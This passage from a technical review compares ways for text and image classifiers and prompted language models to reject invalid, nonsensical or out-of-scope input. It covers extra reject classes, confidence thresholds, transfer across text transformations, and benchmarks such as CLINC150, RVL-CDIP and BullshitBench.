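As the theory predicts, s_1 is almost perfect on outliers from the same source as in training. It also does best on house numbers, which look nothing like the ordinary images. But it does worst when the outliers resemble the ordinary images, as with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. These outliers are small photos of objects, much like the valid images, and the only sign that they are invalid is the classifier's difficulty in choosing a label. The scores s_2 and s_3 take that difficulty into account, and they give similar results in most rows. Much of the difference between the two methods in these tests therefore comes from how the score is computed from the output, not from whether the network has an extra label.

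Word salad presents the opposite difficulty when its words point clearly to one label. Then m is high, and only p(i|x) can indicate that the text is invalid. For such text, s_1 should do better than s_2 or s_3 if the classifier learned to recognise it from the training examples. None of these image experiments tests that case.

Two further comparisons point in opposite directions. In *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024) used three selections of classes from ImageNet, a large image collection, and found that an extra "garbage class" did worse than training for equal probabilities. However, they scaled the garbage-class loss so that all outliers together counted as much as the images of a single ordinary class, whereas in equal-probability training each outlier counted as much as each ordinary image. The garbage class may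 have done worse because its outliers had too little influence.

Bisgin and colleagues also judged both methods by the probabilities of the valid labels, arguing that the garbage class's probability adds no new information. Bitterwolf and colleagues' formulas show that it can. For example, the best valid label has a probability of 0.44 both for an input with p(i|x) = 0.98 and m = 0.45 and for one with p(i|x) = 0.445 and m = 0.99, but the probability of "invalid" is 0.02 for the first input and 0.555 for the second.

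The extra class performed better in *Open Set Medical Diagnosis* (2019), which uses simulated patients with five to eight symptoms each. A small network had to recognise 160 common diseases and reject all others. It was trained to reject outliers using about 100 patients for each of 160 other diseases. The unseen diseases in the test were a third set of 160, chosen because their symptoms overlap with those of the common diseases. The table shows the share of patients with common diseases who received the right diagnosis, at thresholds that let the network wrongly diagnose 10%, 20% or 30% of the patients with unseen diseases.

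| Training | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 74.8% | 89.5% | 93.4% |
| Equal probabilities | 75.2% | 90.8% | 94.7% |
| Extra class | 79.3% | 92.3% | 95.8% |

With 160 labels, s_2 and s_3 are almost the same, so ideal classifiers would have tied. The lead of four points at the strictest threshold must come from how well the networks learned. The lead also depends on the set-up. In a second experiment, *Open Set Medical Diagnosis* combined four networks trained on data from different hospitals and clinics. The extra class was better when the most confident network decided, but equal-probability training was better when an additional network learned to combine the answers.

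### Unsupported requests: the CLINC150 benchmark

Researchers have tested the extra class on text most directly with CLINC150, a collection of requests to a digital assistant that Larson and colleagues published in 2019. It contains 22,500 requests that belong to 150 intents, such as transferring money or asking for a joke, and 1,200 that belong to none. Crowd workers wrote both kinds, so the unsupported requests, such as "How are my sports teams doing", resemble the supported ones in style. When workers wrote to prompts designed to produce unsupported requests, only about 69% of the results fell outside the 150 intents.

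Larson and colleagues compared the extra class with a confidence threshold, which they set to give the best validation score when "unsupported" counted as one more intent. For BERT, the threshold caught more unsupported requests than the extra class in every version of the data where they tried both:

| Training data | Extra class: caught | Extra class: accuracy | Threshold: caught | Threshold: accuracy |
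|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 requests per intent | 40.3% | 96.9% | 52.3% | 96.2% |
| 50 per intent | 40.9% | 96.4% | 58.9% | 96.2% |
| 25 to 100 per intent | 43.8% | 96.3% | 52.8% | 95.9% |

Accuracy here is the share of supported requests given the correct intent. All three versions have only 100 unsupported training requests. With 250, the extra class caught 59.2% of unsupported requests, more than the threshold caught in any of the three versions, but Larson and colleagues didn't rerun the threshold on that data. The separate detector, also trained with 250, caught at most 46.5%.

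This ranking is the reverse of the one for word salad, where thresholding came last by a wide margin. The supply of invalid examples probably matters. Gupta and colleagues could generate as many as they liked and used up to 4.5 for every valid one, while CLINC150 has fewer than one unsupported request for every hundred supported ones. The type of invalid input probably matters too. An unsupported request often contains no strong clue to any of the 150 intents, so confidence tends to fall, whereas shuffling a sentence leaves its clues in place.

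The threshold was less dependable with other classifiers. On the full data, it caught more unsupported requests than the extra class did for six of the seven classifiers. The exception was Rasa, a toolkit for building assistants. But on the smaller set, the threshold for Rasa caught only 1.0% of unsupported requests, compared with 55.0% for the extra class. On the set with unequal numbers of examples per intent, the thresholds for Rasa and for a support vector machine caught none. Larson and colleagues did not test entropy regularisation, so their CLINC150 results don't show whether the same unsupported examples work better as an extra class or in an entropy penalty.

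The extra class has improved little on this benchmark since 2019. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) trained RoBERTa with an extra class of 250 unsupported requests. The model identified 58.1% of the unsupported test requests and labelled 96.0% of the supported ones correctly, almost the same as BERT's 59.2% and 96.7%.

Their results also show that the classifier was extremely reluctant to reject. They report an F1 score of 73.0%, which combines the detection rate R with the precision P, the share of rejected requests that were really unsupported:

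F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

With R = 58.1%, P must be about 98%, so RoBERTa rejected 581 of the 1,000 unsupported requests and only about 11 of the 4,500 supported ones (0.2%). A prompted language model in the same study, Claude Haiku 4.5, caught 85.6% of the unsupported requests with an F1 score of 85.0%. By the same calculation, it wrongly rejected about 158 supported requests (3.5%). Because the two systems reject at such different rates, their detection rates alone don't show which one better separates supported from unsupported requests. RoBERTa would catch more if it rejected requests at a lower "unsupported" probability than the top-label rule requires, but Rodrigues and Vas don't report results for other thresholds.

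Adding a "none" option also doesn't determine how readily a model will use it. *Benchmarking candidate coverage and rejection policy transfer in typed decision models* (2026) tests models that receive a short list of candidate intents from CLINC150 and can choose one of them or "none". When the list grew from two candidates to ten, the share of unsupported requests that a model called Laya caught rose from 83% to 99%, but the share of requests it wrongly rejected when the correct intent was on the list rose from 15.2% to 48.8%. Detection fell for two other models, from 84% to 75% for Jev and from 85% to 63% for Qwen, though their false-rejection rates stayed below Laya's. The longer lists also contained the correct intent for more requests, so the number of candidates wasn't the only change. The test included only 100 unsupported requests, which makes differences of a few points unreliable,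 but Laya's increase in wrong rejections is too large to be chance.

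## Does training on some invalid texts teach a model to reject others?

Developers can train a classifier only on the kinds of invalid text they think of, and other kinds may turn up in use. Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers with an invalid class on one transformation at a time and tested each on all nine. The classifiers rejected 99% of invalid texts made with the transformation they had trained on, but only 60% of the others on average. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* calls an explicit outlier class an upper bound "of sorts", because the method assumes that the developer knows the outliers in advance.

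### Training on one transformation and testing on the rest

Each row of the table gives the percentage of invalid texts that one classifier rejected, for each type of transformation. The figure for the transformation it was trained on is in bold, and the last column is the average over the other eight.

| Trained on | Sort | Reverse | Shuffle | CopySort | Replace | Repeat | Drop | CopyOne | PBSMT | Other eight |
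|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort | **100** | 100 | 99 | 99 | 41 | 77 | 29 | 89 | 49 | 73 |
| Reverse | 99 | **100** | 99 | 98 | 33 | 75 | 18 | 87 | 46 | 69 |
| Shuffle | 100 | 100 | **100** | 99 | 49 | 81 | 33 | 84 | 52 | 75 |
| CopySort | 75 | 78 | 68 | **100** | 1 | 10 | 1 | 30 | 0 | 33 |
| Replace | 50 | 87 | 49 | 4 | **99** | 45 | 19 | 36 | 65 | 45 |
| Repeat | 81 | 97 | 79 | 99 | 22 | **100** | 33 | 99 | 58 | 71 |
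| Drop | 91 | 95 | 94 | 98 | 83 | 99 | **95** | 98 | 42 | 87 |
| CopyOne | 55 | 80 | 50 | 11 | 45 | 56 | 16 | **100** | 13 | 41 |
| PBSMT | 25 | 41 | 21 | 37 | 77 | 65 | 59 | 79 | **99** | 51 |

Gupta and colleagues don't name the dataset. It must be MNLI, SNLI or QQP, because CopySort and CopyOne need two texts and MRPC has no translation examples.

A classifier trained to reject texts made by one of the four transformations that change word order also rejects, on average, 93% of texts made by the other three. For the four gradient-based transformations, the average is 54%, the same as between transformations from different groups. The paper's conclusion that protection carries over within a group of similar transformations is therefore true of the word-order group but not of the gradient-based one.

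### What the classifiers seem to have learned

A classifier trained on Sort also rejected 99.8% of reversed texts and 99.4% of shuffled ones. It must have learned something more general about word order than a check for alphabetical order, though that check could have worked well on its own training texts. It rejected only 29% of Drop's outputs, in which the remaining words keep their original order.

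CopySort's outputs contain an easier clue, because the two texts have the same words. The classifier trained on them still caught 75% of the sorted texts and 78% of the reversed ones, so it had learned something about word order, but less reliably than the classifiers trained on Sort, Reverse or Shuffle. If it had used only the shared words, it would have missed most sorted, reversed and shuffled texts, which share no more words with their partner than the original did. If it had checked only for alphabetical order, it would have caught the sorted texts but missed the reversed ones. The classifier caught 1.0% of Replace's outputs, 0.7% of Drop's and 0.05% of the translations.

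Transfer can therefore work much better in one direction than the other. Training on Sort catches 99% of CopySort texts, while training on CopySort catches 75% of Sort texts. With Repeat and CopySort the difference is much larger, 99% against 10%. A model trained on examples without an easy clue can learn a rule that also covers examples with the clue, but the reverse is less likely.

Training on Drop transfers best, perhaps because its outputs contain few easy clues. They have no alphabetical order, copied text or random vocabulary. They are about half as long as the originals, but the classifier can't have relied on length alone, because it caught 91% to 95% of the reordered texts, which are as long as the originals. Drop puts words side by side that don't belong together, as the word-order transformations do, and the classifier probably learned to detect this.

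The translation system (PBSMT) assembles phrases from real sentences, so neighbouring words fit together more often. That may be why the classifier trained on Drop rejected only 42% of its outputs. The classifier trained on translations rejected 98.6%, although crowd workers had judged only 79.9% of such translations invalid. If the same share of the test texts was invalid, the classifier rejected at least 93% of the translations that people could understand. It seems to have learned the translation system's style, whether or not the text made sense.

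The transfer results don't include false-rejection rates. The classifier trained on Drop may catch more invalid text partly because it rejects more text overall, including valid text.

Gupta and colleagues report results only for classifiers trained on one transformation or on all nine. Training on eight and testing on the ninth would better show how well a classifier trained on many kinds of nonsense handles a new one. The best result from training on a single other transformation gives a rough estimate. For six of the transformations, this catches more than 98% of the texts. The best figure is 83% for Replace, 65% for translations and 59% for Drop. Training on eight together might do better.

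A separate detector generalised well in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (Krishna, Tomar and colleagues, 2019). It uses a BERT classifier's scores and internal representation of a text to classify the text as real or fake. They trained it on MNLI pairs and on fake pairs made from altered Wikipedia sentences. It was 99.3% accurate on new pairs of the same kinds, 99.1% when the fakes were random words and 87.4% when they were shuffled MNLI pairs. If half of the pairs in each test were real, it caught only about 75% of the shuffled pairs. Shuffled pairs contain the same words as real MNLI pairs, so a detector that had partly learned to recognise Wikipedia's vocabulary would miss some of them.

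Training on meaningful text can also help a model detect nonsense. Krishna and colleagues tested a BERT model trained on SQuAD 2.0, a version of the reading test in which a third of the questions have no answer in the paragraph. The model responded "no answer" to 97.2% of random-word questions about random-word paragraphs, and to 78.6% of questions when the paragraphs came from Wikipedia and the questions were jumbles of their words.

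### Choosing the training outliers

Research on images also shows that outliers with easy clues make poor training examples. Hendrycks and colleagues tried making outliers for Outlier Exposure by adding noise to images. The classifier quickly memorised what the noise looked like and detected new kinds of outlier no better than before.

More elaborate artificial outliers helped only a little. A generator network trained to produce images that were hard to classify raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 88.1% to 89.6%. Fine-tuning the same classifier on real photographs raised it to 97.2%. The photographs didn't have to resemble the test outliers. A house-number classifier trained to reject natural photographs also learned to reject emojis and letters from street signs.

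Outliers that resemble the ordinary data, like the filtered Wikipedia sentences, contain fewer superficial clues, but emphasising difficult outliers can weaken detection of easy ones. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave the hardest images more weight in training, detection improved on the hardest test outliers but became slightly worse on plain noise. A training set may therefore need obvious nonsense as well as texts that closely resemble valid input.

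The variety of invalid examples used in training matters more than their number. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with outliers from different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes and measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which takes into account how rare outliers are. The area was 78.5% with ten classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50, and adding more classes barely helped. Cutting a collection of 80 million outlier images to 50,000 made almost no difference.

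Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022), in *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, found that training on even a few outliers can be enough to teach a model to reject others. They trained networks to separate one class of photographs from everything else. With 256 random photographs as outliers, an ordinary yes-or-no classifier beat the best previous method on a selection of 30 ImageNet classes. The choice of outlier mattered most when there was only one. On ten of these classes, the best single outlier they could find gave an average AUROC of 75.5%, and the worst gave 26.3%, far below chance.

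Training on random photographs was of little use for finding faults in manufactured objects such as screws. The yes-or-no classifier reached an AUROC of about 66%, compared with about 99% for a specialised method, and adding more photographs hardly helped. A damaged screw differs from a good one in a small detail, and pictures of unrelated things don't teach a network to detect it. Likewise, random strings of words might not teach a text classifier to detect that a sentence is missing a few words.

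Features that help detect one kind of outlier can be useless for detecting another. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, measured how far outliers lay from the training data in a network's internal representation. When they kept only the 32 directions that best separated ImageNet from one set of outliers, detection of those outliers improved, but detection of two other sets became considerably worse.

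The nine transformations can produce millions of texts, but only of nine kinds. The experiments on variety suggest that adding a tenth kind would help more than adding another million texts of the existing kinds.

### Outliers near the data and far from it

Vernekar and colleagues used two-dimensional data to compare adding an extra class with training for equal probabilities. The valid data formed two round clusters, centred on (−10, 0) and (10, 0), each with a standard deviation of 1. Any point more than three standard deviations from both centres counted as an outlier. The test outliers were spread evenly over a square that ran from −50 to 50 in each direction.

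When the training outliers lay close around the clusters, the network with an extra "reject" class rejected distant points, while the network trained to assign outliers equal class probabilities stayed confident about them. When the training outliers were spread over the whole square, both methods worked and neither was clearly better.

The difference comes from how the scores grow with distance. In a ReLU network, each label's score eventually changes linearly as a point moves outwards. Suppose that, at distance r from the centre of a cluster, the two labels have scores of 0.5r and 0.3r + 0.8. At r = 4, where the training outliers lie, both scores are 2 and the probabilities are equal, as intended. At r = 40, the scores are 20 and 12.8, and confidence in the first label is 0.999. To keep the probabilities equal at every distance, the scores would have to grow at exactly the same rate.

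An extra "reject" class becomes the most probable at large r if its score grows faster than the other classes' scores. With a score of 2r − 2, for example, its probability is 0.96 at r = 4 and almost 1 at r = 40. But training doesn't force this score to grow fastest in every direction, and Vernekar and colleagues say that they cannot guarantee it. Rejection also depends on having outliers all around the clusters. The outliers that the researchers made with a generator network covered only part of the edge, even in two dimensions.

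This is a toy case. A text can't move ever farther from the training data as a point in a plane can, and nobody knows how to surround all valid sentences with invalid ones. Drop's good transfer fits the idea that near misses make useful training examples, since crowd workers found 14% of its outputs comprehensible. But Gupta and colleagues tested transfer only with the invalid class, so their results can't show whether entropy regularisation generalises less well to new kinds of nonsense, as the experiment in the plane might suggest.

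### Unusual valid text

A classifier that learns a broad idea of invalid text may also reject valid text that looks odd. For example, typing errors break words into unfamiliar fragments. Replace also fills its texts with random fragments, so a classifier trained on it might reject a badly typed review whose label is still clear.

The best measurements of false rejection come from Al-Negheimish and colleagues, who trained BERT to put shuffled text in an extra "invalid" class. The measurements cover new sources of text but not typing errors, dialect or second-language writing. The classifier trained on MNLI wrongly rejected 1.36% of pairs in the main MNLI validation set and 1.25% in a second one, which contains kinds of writing absent from the training data. On the three parts of ANLI, whose premises are typically three times as long, it wrongly rejected 0.70%, 0.50% and 1.33%. So a change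 of source or length didn't in itself lead to more false rejections.

The results on CoLA, the grammar task, come closest to testing whether the classifier rejects odd but valid sentences. About 30% of CoLA's sentences are ungrammatical, but they are valid input because "unacceptable" is one of the task's labels. The classifier wrongly rejected 22 of 967 sentences (2.30%). Even if all 22 were ungrammatical, it rejected less than 8% of the ungrammatical ones. But it had trained on similar sentences labelled "unacceptable", which taught it not to reject them. A classifier for MNLI or film reviews doesn't get this training unless its developer adds misspelled or ungrammatical texts with their proper labels.

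These figures exclude very short texts, because Al-Negheimish and colleagues left out examples with a text of fewer than three words (5% of the MNLI pairs and 7% of the CoLA sentences). A classifier trained on shortened texts might reject "Not really", which could be a good hypothesis. Gupta and colleagues' Drop classifier rejected 94.8% of Drop's outputs, although crowd workers had called only 85.8% of them invalid. If 85.8% of the test texts were also invalid, the classifier rejected at least 63% of the fragments that people could understand.

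Valid sentences can resemble transformed text in other ways. Al-Negheimish and colleagues found that accuracy fell on some pairs whose hypothesis follows from the premise and uses only words from it. They suggest that BERT had stopped using shared words as a sign of entailment. BERT may also have rejected some of these hypotheses because they resemble shuffled premises, but they don't report how many it rejected.

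Detecting AI-written text is a related problem, and the rate of false alarms there can depend heavily on the threshold. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) measured how often a detector wrongly flagged human writing from different groups. At the detector's default threshold, it flagged 46.5% of texts in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. At a threshold that catches 90% of AI text, it flagged none of the Hinglish texts and about 0.1% of texts in African-American English and of essays by learners of English, but 8% of formal essays by native speakers.

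Detectors of AI text wrongly reject formal essays most often, because these resemble fluent AI text. A detector of nonsense is probably more likely to reject dialect and learners' English. An overall false-rejection rate could hide this problem. If 5% of valid texts are in a dialect and the classifier rejects 20% of those but only 1% of the rest, the overall rate is just under 2%.

### Searching for nonsense that gets through

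Detection rates describe a fixed set of test texts, but a person can keep trying until one gets through. On MNLI, the invalid class missed 2.9% of invalid texts. If each attempt has that chance of success independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

1 − 0.971^100 = 0.95

A search that uses the classifier's output to choose the next attempt can succeed much faster.

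*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) tested an extra class against such a search on images, several years before Gupta and colleagues used one for text. Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly changed images at random and kept the changes that raised a network's confidence in some label. The results included images that people couldn't recognise but that a network classified as handwritten digits with 99.99% confidence. Nguyen and colleagues then labelled these images as an extra class, trained a new network and repeated the search against it.

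They trained fifteen networks in turn this way, each time adding the images that had fooled the earlier ones to the training data. *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015) gives the median confidence for the new images at each stage. It fell to 72.5% for the fourth network and 76.1% for the seventh, but was 99.96% for the eighth and 99.15% for the fifteenth. By then, about a quarter of the training images belonged to the extra class. The error rate on real digits stayed at about 1% throughout, so it did not reveal the weakness.

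The extra class worked better on ImageNet, with its 1,000 ordinary classes. After one round of retraining, the median confidence reached by the search fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that their artificial images are easier to tell from photographs than from handwritten digits. The new network also put 45 of 70 images from the website Picbreeder in the extra class. Picbreeder's users had made these images with the same kind of generator, but selected them to look like recognisable things. The network had learned the generator's style, much as the text classifier trained on translations seems to have done.

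The closest experiment on text is Feng and colleagues' second round of input reduction, which still found very short SNLI hypotheses after training with the entropy term. Their networks had no "invalid" label, and the search didn't require high confidence, so the result doesn't show how well a model with that label would reject the texts a search finds.

An attacker may send a model meaningless text in order to copy it, and Krishna and colleagues made fairly accurate copies this way. Rejecting such queries makes copying harder, but they warn that a determined attacker could look for nonsense that a detector misses because it was trained on only one kind. They also point out that a detector helps only where real queries are hard to collect, since otherwise an attacker can send ordinary text, which the service has to answer.

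## What changes when the classifier is a prompted language model?

A prompted language model gets its "invalid" label from an instruction rather than from thousands of training examples. The prompt lists the labels, adds an option such as "none of the above" and ends with the text to classify, and the model writes its answer. A developer can add or reword the option without retraining the model, but only the prompt's wording defines which inputs count as valid.

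### Where the label and the confidence come from

A fine-tuned classifier with K labels produces one score per label and can't output anything outside those labels. A language model's softmax covers its whole vocabulary, and the model writes a label one token at a time, so it can answer with a label that isn't on the list. The probability of a label is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A developer who can see these probabilities can rescale them to sum to 1 over the listed labels and apply a confidence threshold as before. Scores such as AP-OOD and HolUE need the network's internal vectors, which users of a hosted model normally can't see.

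Rescaling brings back the defect of the ordinary softmax. To measure confidence, Terven and colleagues show the language model Qwen3-14B a question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and compare the scores z of the tokens "True" and "False":

P(True) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_True − z_False)))

If "True" has a probability of 0.30, "False" 0.10 and all other tokens 0.60, P(True) is 0.75. It is also 0.75 if the two probabilities are 0.003 and 0.001, although neither word is then a likely answer.

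Developers can also prompt the model to state its confidence, for example as a percentage. Earlier research reviewed by Terven and colleagues found that this stated confidence is often too high. A model's statements can also lack information that its probabilities contain. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, notes that the probabilities of base models, which have only learned to predict text, reveal whether a sentence is grammatical, yet these models appear unable to give that judgement when asked.

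### A reject option for scanned documents

Larson and Leach tested a reject option in a prompt in their October 2026 audit, *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*. RVL-CDIP contains 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against US tobacco companies, in 16 categories such as letter, invoice and resume. The test used 2,909 documents that fit none of the categories, including court filings, sheet music and timelines. Four language models read the text that a text-recognition program had extracted from each page.

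The prompts listed the 16 categories and "none_of_the_above". They instructed the model to choose this option only if the document belonged to no category, and to pick the more likely category if it was undecided between two. This instruction distinguishes novelty rejection from ambiguity rejection, which a confidence threshold can't do. The table shows the percentage of documents rejected with three versions of the prompt.

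| Model | Category names only | Definitions based on RVL-CDIP | General definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 62.2 | 50.7 | 64.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 37.2 | 52.4 | 59.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 13.1 | 8.3 | 20.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.1 | 6.5 | 8.0 |

Wording alone changed gpt-oss-20b's detection rate by 22 points. Definitions based on RVL-CDIP raised the rate for two models and lowered it for the other two.

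Mistral 7B's rates also depend on what counts as a rejection. In 53% to 64% of its rejections, it output a category that was not on the list, such as "legal_document". Larson and Leach count these answers as detections because the model had recognised that no listed category fitted. The model output "none_of_the_above" for only 4% to 8% of the documents.

Larson and Leach did not measure how often the models reject documents that do belong to a category, so the detection rates do not show how well each model separates valid documents from invalid ones. General definitions gave the highest detection rate for every model, but perhaps only because they made the models reject more documents of both kinds. Similarly, longer lists of options raised both Laya's detection rate and its false-rejection rate on assistant requests.

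The audit does give a false-rejection rate for confidence thresholds. Larson and Leach collected 1,002 newer documents that belong to the 16 categories. At a threshold that accepts 95% of them, a RoBERTa classifier trained on RVL-CDIP rejects 30.7% of the out-of-scope documents, and BERT rejects 24.8%. Qwen 3 32B rejects about twice as many, but we can't tell how many valid documents it would also reject.

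A confidence threshold can also work without any training on the task. Jev 1.13, a model built to choose among given options, assigns each option a probability. Its confidence separated the newer valid documents from the out-of-scope ones with an AUROC of 86.0%, compared with 81.4% for BERT and 82.2% for RoBERTa. Training on corrected labels raised BERT to 87.2% and RoBERTa to 89.4%. On the old tobacco documents, Jev did much worse than BERT (70.9% against 83.8%), probably because it also classifies those documents less accurately.

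All this is indirect evidence about how models handle invalid text, because the out-of-scope documents are well-formed. A model can reject a court filing based on its meaning, but word salad has no coherent meaning.

The audit also shows that a valid document can reach a classifier as garbled text. On handwritten pages, the outputs of two text-recognition programs had a median word overlap of 9%, so at least one program must have misread or missed most of the words. These pages still have a correct category, and a model that rejects all garbled text would reject many of them.

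### Is scrambled text invalid if a model can restore it?

In *Unnatural Error Correction* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 could read text that most people can't. Cao and colleagues scrambled all the letters within each word, so that "Jon Rahm won the 2023 Masters" became "oJn amRh wno het 2023 Meatsrs". When they asked GPT-4 to restore such sentences, it removed over 95% of the edit distance, the number of single-character changes between the scrambled sentence and the original.

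They also asked questions about scrambled news reports, without asking for a restoration. To exclude what a model could answer without the report, they compared its accuracy with its accuracy on reports made of random letters:

share kept = (accuracy on scrambled − accuracy on random) / (accuracy on original − accuracy on random)

GPT-4 kept 87.8%. On mathematics problems with scrambled wording, its accuracy fell only from 66.9% to 64.2%, while GPT-3.5-turbo's fell from 52.8% to 29.9%.

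Gupta and colleagues checked that their altered texts were invalid by asking people whether the texts were comprehensible. For a model that reads scrambled text better than people do, a more useful test is to ask which original texts could have produced the damaged one. If all the plausible originals have the same label, the damaged text has that label too, but if their labels differ, any restoration is a guess.

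By this test, some of the nine destructive transformations don't destroy the label. Reverse loses nothing, because reading the words backwards restores the sentence. Crowd workers still judged almost all of its outputs invalid. A shuffled film review may have many possible originals that are all positive. But the shuffled sentence about the cat and the mouse has two possible originals with different meanings, and the label of many premise–hypothesis pairs would depend on which one was used. CopyOne removes the original question, so no model can recover it.

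Scrambling the letters in a word is usually more like a spelling mistake than like shuffling the words in a sentence. *Word Form Matters* (Wei, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found that language models restore scrambled words mainly from their form and less from context. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) trained BERT on text in which the inner letters of words were reordered and found that most of the information survived. Reordering all the letters of a word lost some of the information.

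Restoring word order is harder, and a failed attempt can look like a success. In *Language Re-generation*, Mohammadi, Frank and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2 models on 100,000 pairs of shuffled and original sentences. The models exactly restored 23% of fully shuffled sentences of about 12 words. They restored almost no sentences of about 47 words, but still produced fluent English. Such output gives a classifier no sign of damage, and the label it receives may differ from the original's. Newer models would probably restore more sentences, but they can't recover an order that the words don't determine.

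Kang, He and colleagues (2026) avoided this ambiguity in *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* by using 3,543 fixed four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, each with only one accepted order. They gave twelve language models all 23 wrong orders of each expression and asked for the original and its meaning. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models restored between 12% and 31% of the inputs. They often explained the meaning correctly without restoring the order. In Korean, whose characters represent sounds, the average was 5.7%, barely above the 4.3% expected from picking one of the other 23 orders at random.

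### Recovering the meaning without noticing the damage

A correct answer to a damaged text doesn't show that the model detected the damage. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) gave five language models questions with deleted, replaced or misspelled words, or with irrelevant sentences inserted. They left the answer choices and the key passage intact, so every question still had its correct answer. The models often gave that answer without being told to repair the text. Small networks trained only on undamaged number sequences did the same, so this ability doesn't require training on damaged input.

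When the repair fails, the answer may contain no warning. Garg and Beck therefore trained a linear classifier on the vectors from a language model's first layer to predict which damaged questions the model would get wrong. Its average AUROC was 78%. Flagging the riskiest 10% of inputs caught about 26% of all failures, 2.6 times as many as flagging 10% at random. This method thresholds a learned score, but it predicts wrong answers rather than detecting damage.

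A model may still attempt the task even when it detects that the prompt is damaged. *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) garbled the instruction in translation prompts until people could hardly read it, but left the language names and the sentence to translate intact. Models sometimes reported an error or asked for clarification, but they frequently translated the sentence anyway. Some first tried to correct the instruction or treated it as a cipher. This is useful for translation, since the sentence itself was fine.

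*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) measures detection and repair separately, using a filter that runs before the language model. The filter flags words that are rare, that break into many fragments or that a small language model finds improbable. With typing errors in a tenth of the words, its F1 score for finding damaged words was 77% to 81%, and it restored the original word in 67% of cases. A developer could similarly prompt a classifier for two separate answers, the most likely label and whether the text is damaged. The developer could then keep texts that the model can restore while still flagging them as damaged.

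### Training a language model to abstain

Most work on abstention concerns clear questions that a model can't answer, so it is closer to Chow's reject option than to detecting nonsense. Its methods still resemble those used for text classifiers. R-Tuning, described by Terven and colleagues, teaches a model to express uncertainty using examples near the limits of its knowledge. Like the invalid class, it uses labelled examples to add a new kind of answer. TruthRL rewards correct answers, penalises errors and scores abstentions in between. SaySelf, which trains a model to state better confidence estimates, is the closest to entropy regularisation. However, it aims for accurate confidence, while entropy regularisation aims for maximum uncertainty on a chosen set of inputs.

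Terven and colleagues compared several methods on 2,000 trivia questions with Qwen3-14B. They gave the system a confidence threshold for answering, either 65% or 85%, and averaged the results.

| Method | Closest method for text classifiers | Questions answered | Errors among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required confidence stated in the prompt | Invalid label in a prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% |
| Rewards for answering or writing "IDK" (best of four versions) | Invalid class | 27.6% | 22.1% |
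| Threshold on P(True) | Thresholding | 71.0% | 35.7% |
| Threshold on calibrated P(True) | Thresholding | 20.2% | 23.0% |
| Threshold on a trained answer checker | Separate detector | 30.9% | 14.5% |

Calibration made the model answer far fewer questions, but it left the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers at 77.9%, because it didn't change the ranking of the answers. Terven and colleagues trained the checker by fine-tuning a copy of the model on 8,000 proposed answers labelled right or wrong, which raised the AUROC to 85.2%. As with word salad, labelled examples of what to reject improved the results more than adjusting an existing score.

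The results of training with rewards varied too much between runs for any of the planned comparisons between versions to be conclusive. One reason may be that a model learns from these rewards only if it sometimes abstains. A correct answer earns 1 − τ and a wrong one −τ, where τ is the required confidence, so a correct answer always earns one point more. The training compares each answer's reward with the average reward of other answers to the same question. If none of these answers is an abstention, changing τ shifts every reward equally and has no effect on training.

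If a model writes "IDK" with a probability of 2%, there is an 85% chance (0.98^8) that none of eight sampled answers will be "IDK". Ordinary training with an "invalid" label doesn't depend on the model sampling that label, because each invalid example raises the label's score directly, however unlikely the label was.

None of the methods transferred well to NQ-Open, a second set of factual questions. The trained checker answered 9.5% of the questions and got 43.0% of those wrong. Every method did worse than never answering, under the scoring rule that Terven and colleagues used.

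### Nonsense questions

BullshitBench v2, a test by Peter Gostev published by the model-ranking organisation Arena, contains 100 questions about software, finance, law, medicine and physics that use real technical terms but make no sense. Three language models grade each response as clear pushback, partial recognition or acceptance of the nonsense. The share of responses graded as clear pushback ranged from 2% to 91% across 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, Qwen 3.5 reached 78%, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro both reached 48%. Newer versions have since replaced several of these models.

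The test has no valid questions, so a model that objected to every question would score 100%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is also one of the three graders, which agree only about 80% of the time.

Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, a critique of the test's method, argues that the test rewards a refusing style as well as the ability to detect nonsense. Its evidence includes a correlation of 0.965 between a model's score and its agreement with Claude Sonnet 4.6. This is weak evidence, because Sonnet 4.6 pushes back 91% of the time, so any model that usually agrees with it must also push back often. The objection is stronger for partial recognition, where a model detects the problem but doesn't reject the question. In a talk published by AI Engineer, Gostev shows a Gemini response that says a question doesn't really make sense and then answers it anyway.

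Such mixed answers may not help the reader. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) studied how models respond to false statements in users' questions. Some models objected, but often indirectly or with mixed signals, and their responses did little to correct or prevent crowd workers' misconceptions. A classifier that must return one label from a list avoids this problem because it can't combine "none of the above" with another label.

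Models' judgements of what counts as nonsense also differ from people's. In *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts*, Olsen and Padó (2026) asked crowd workers to rate how much sense 200 sentences made, from 1 to 7. The sentences came from collections of odd or impossible ones. Two small language models, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B, rated the sentences clearly lower than the workers did.

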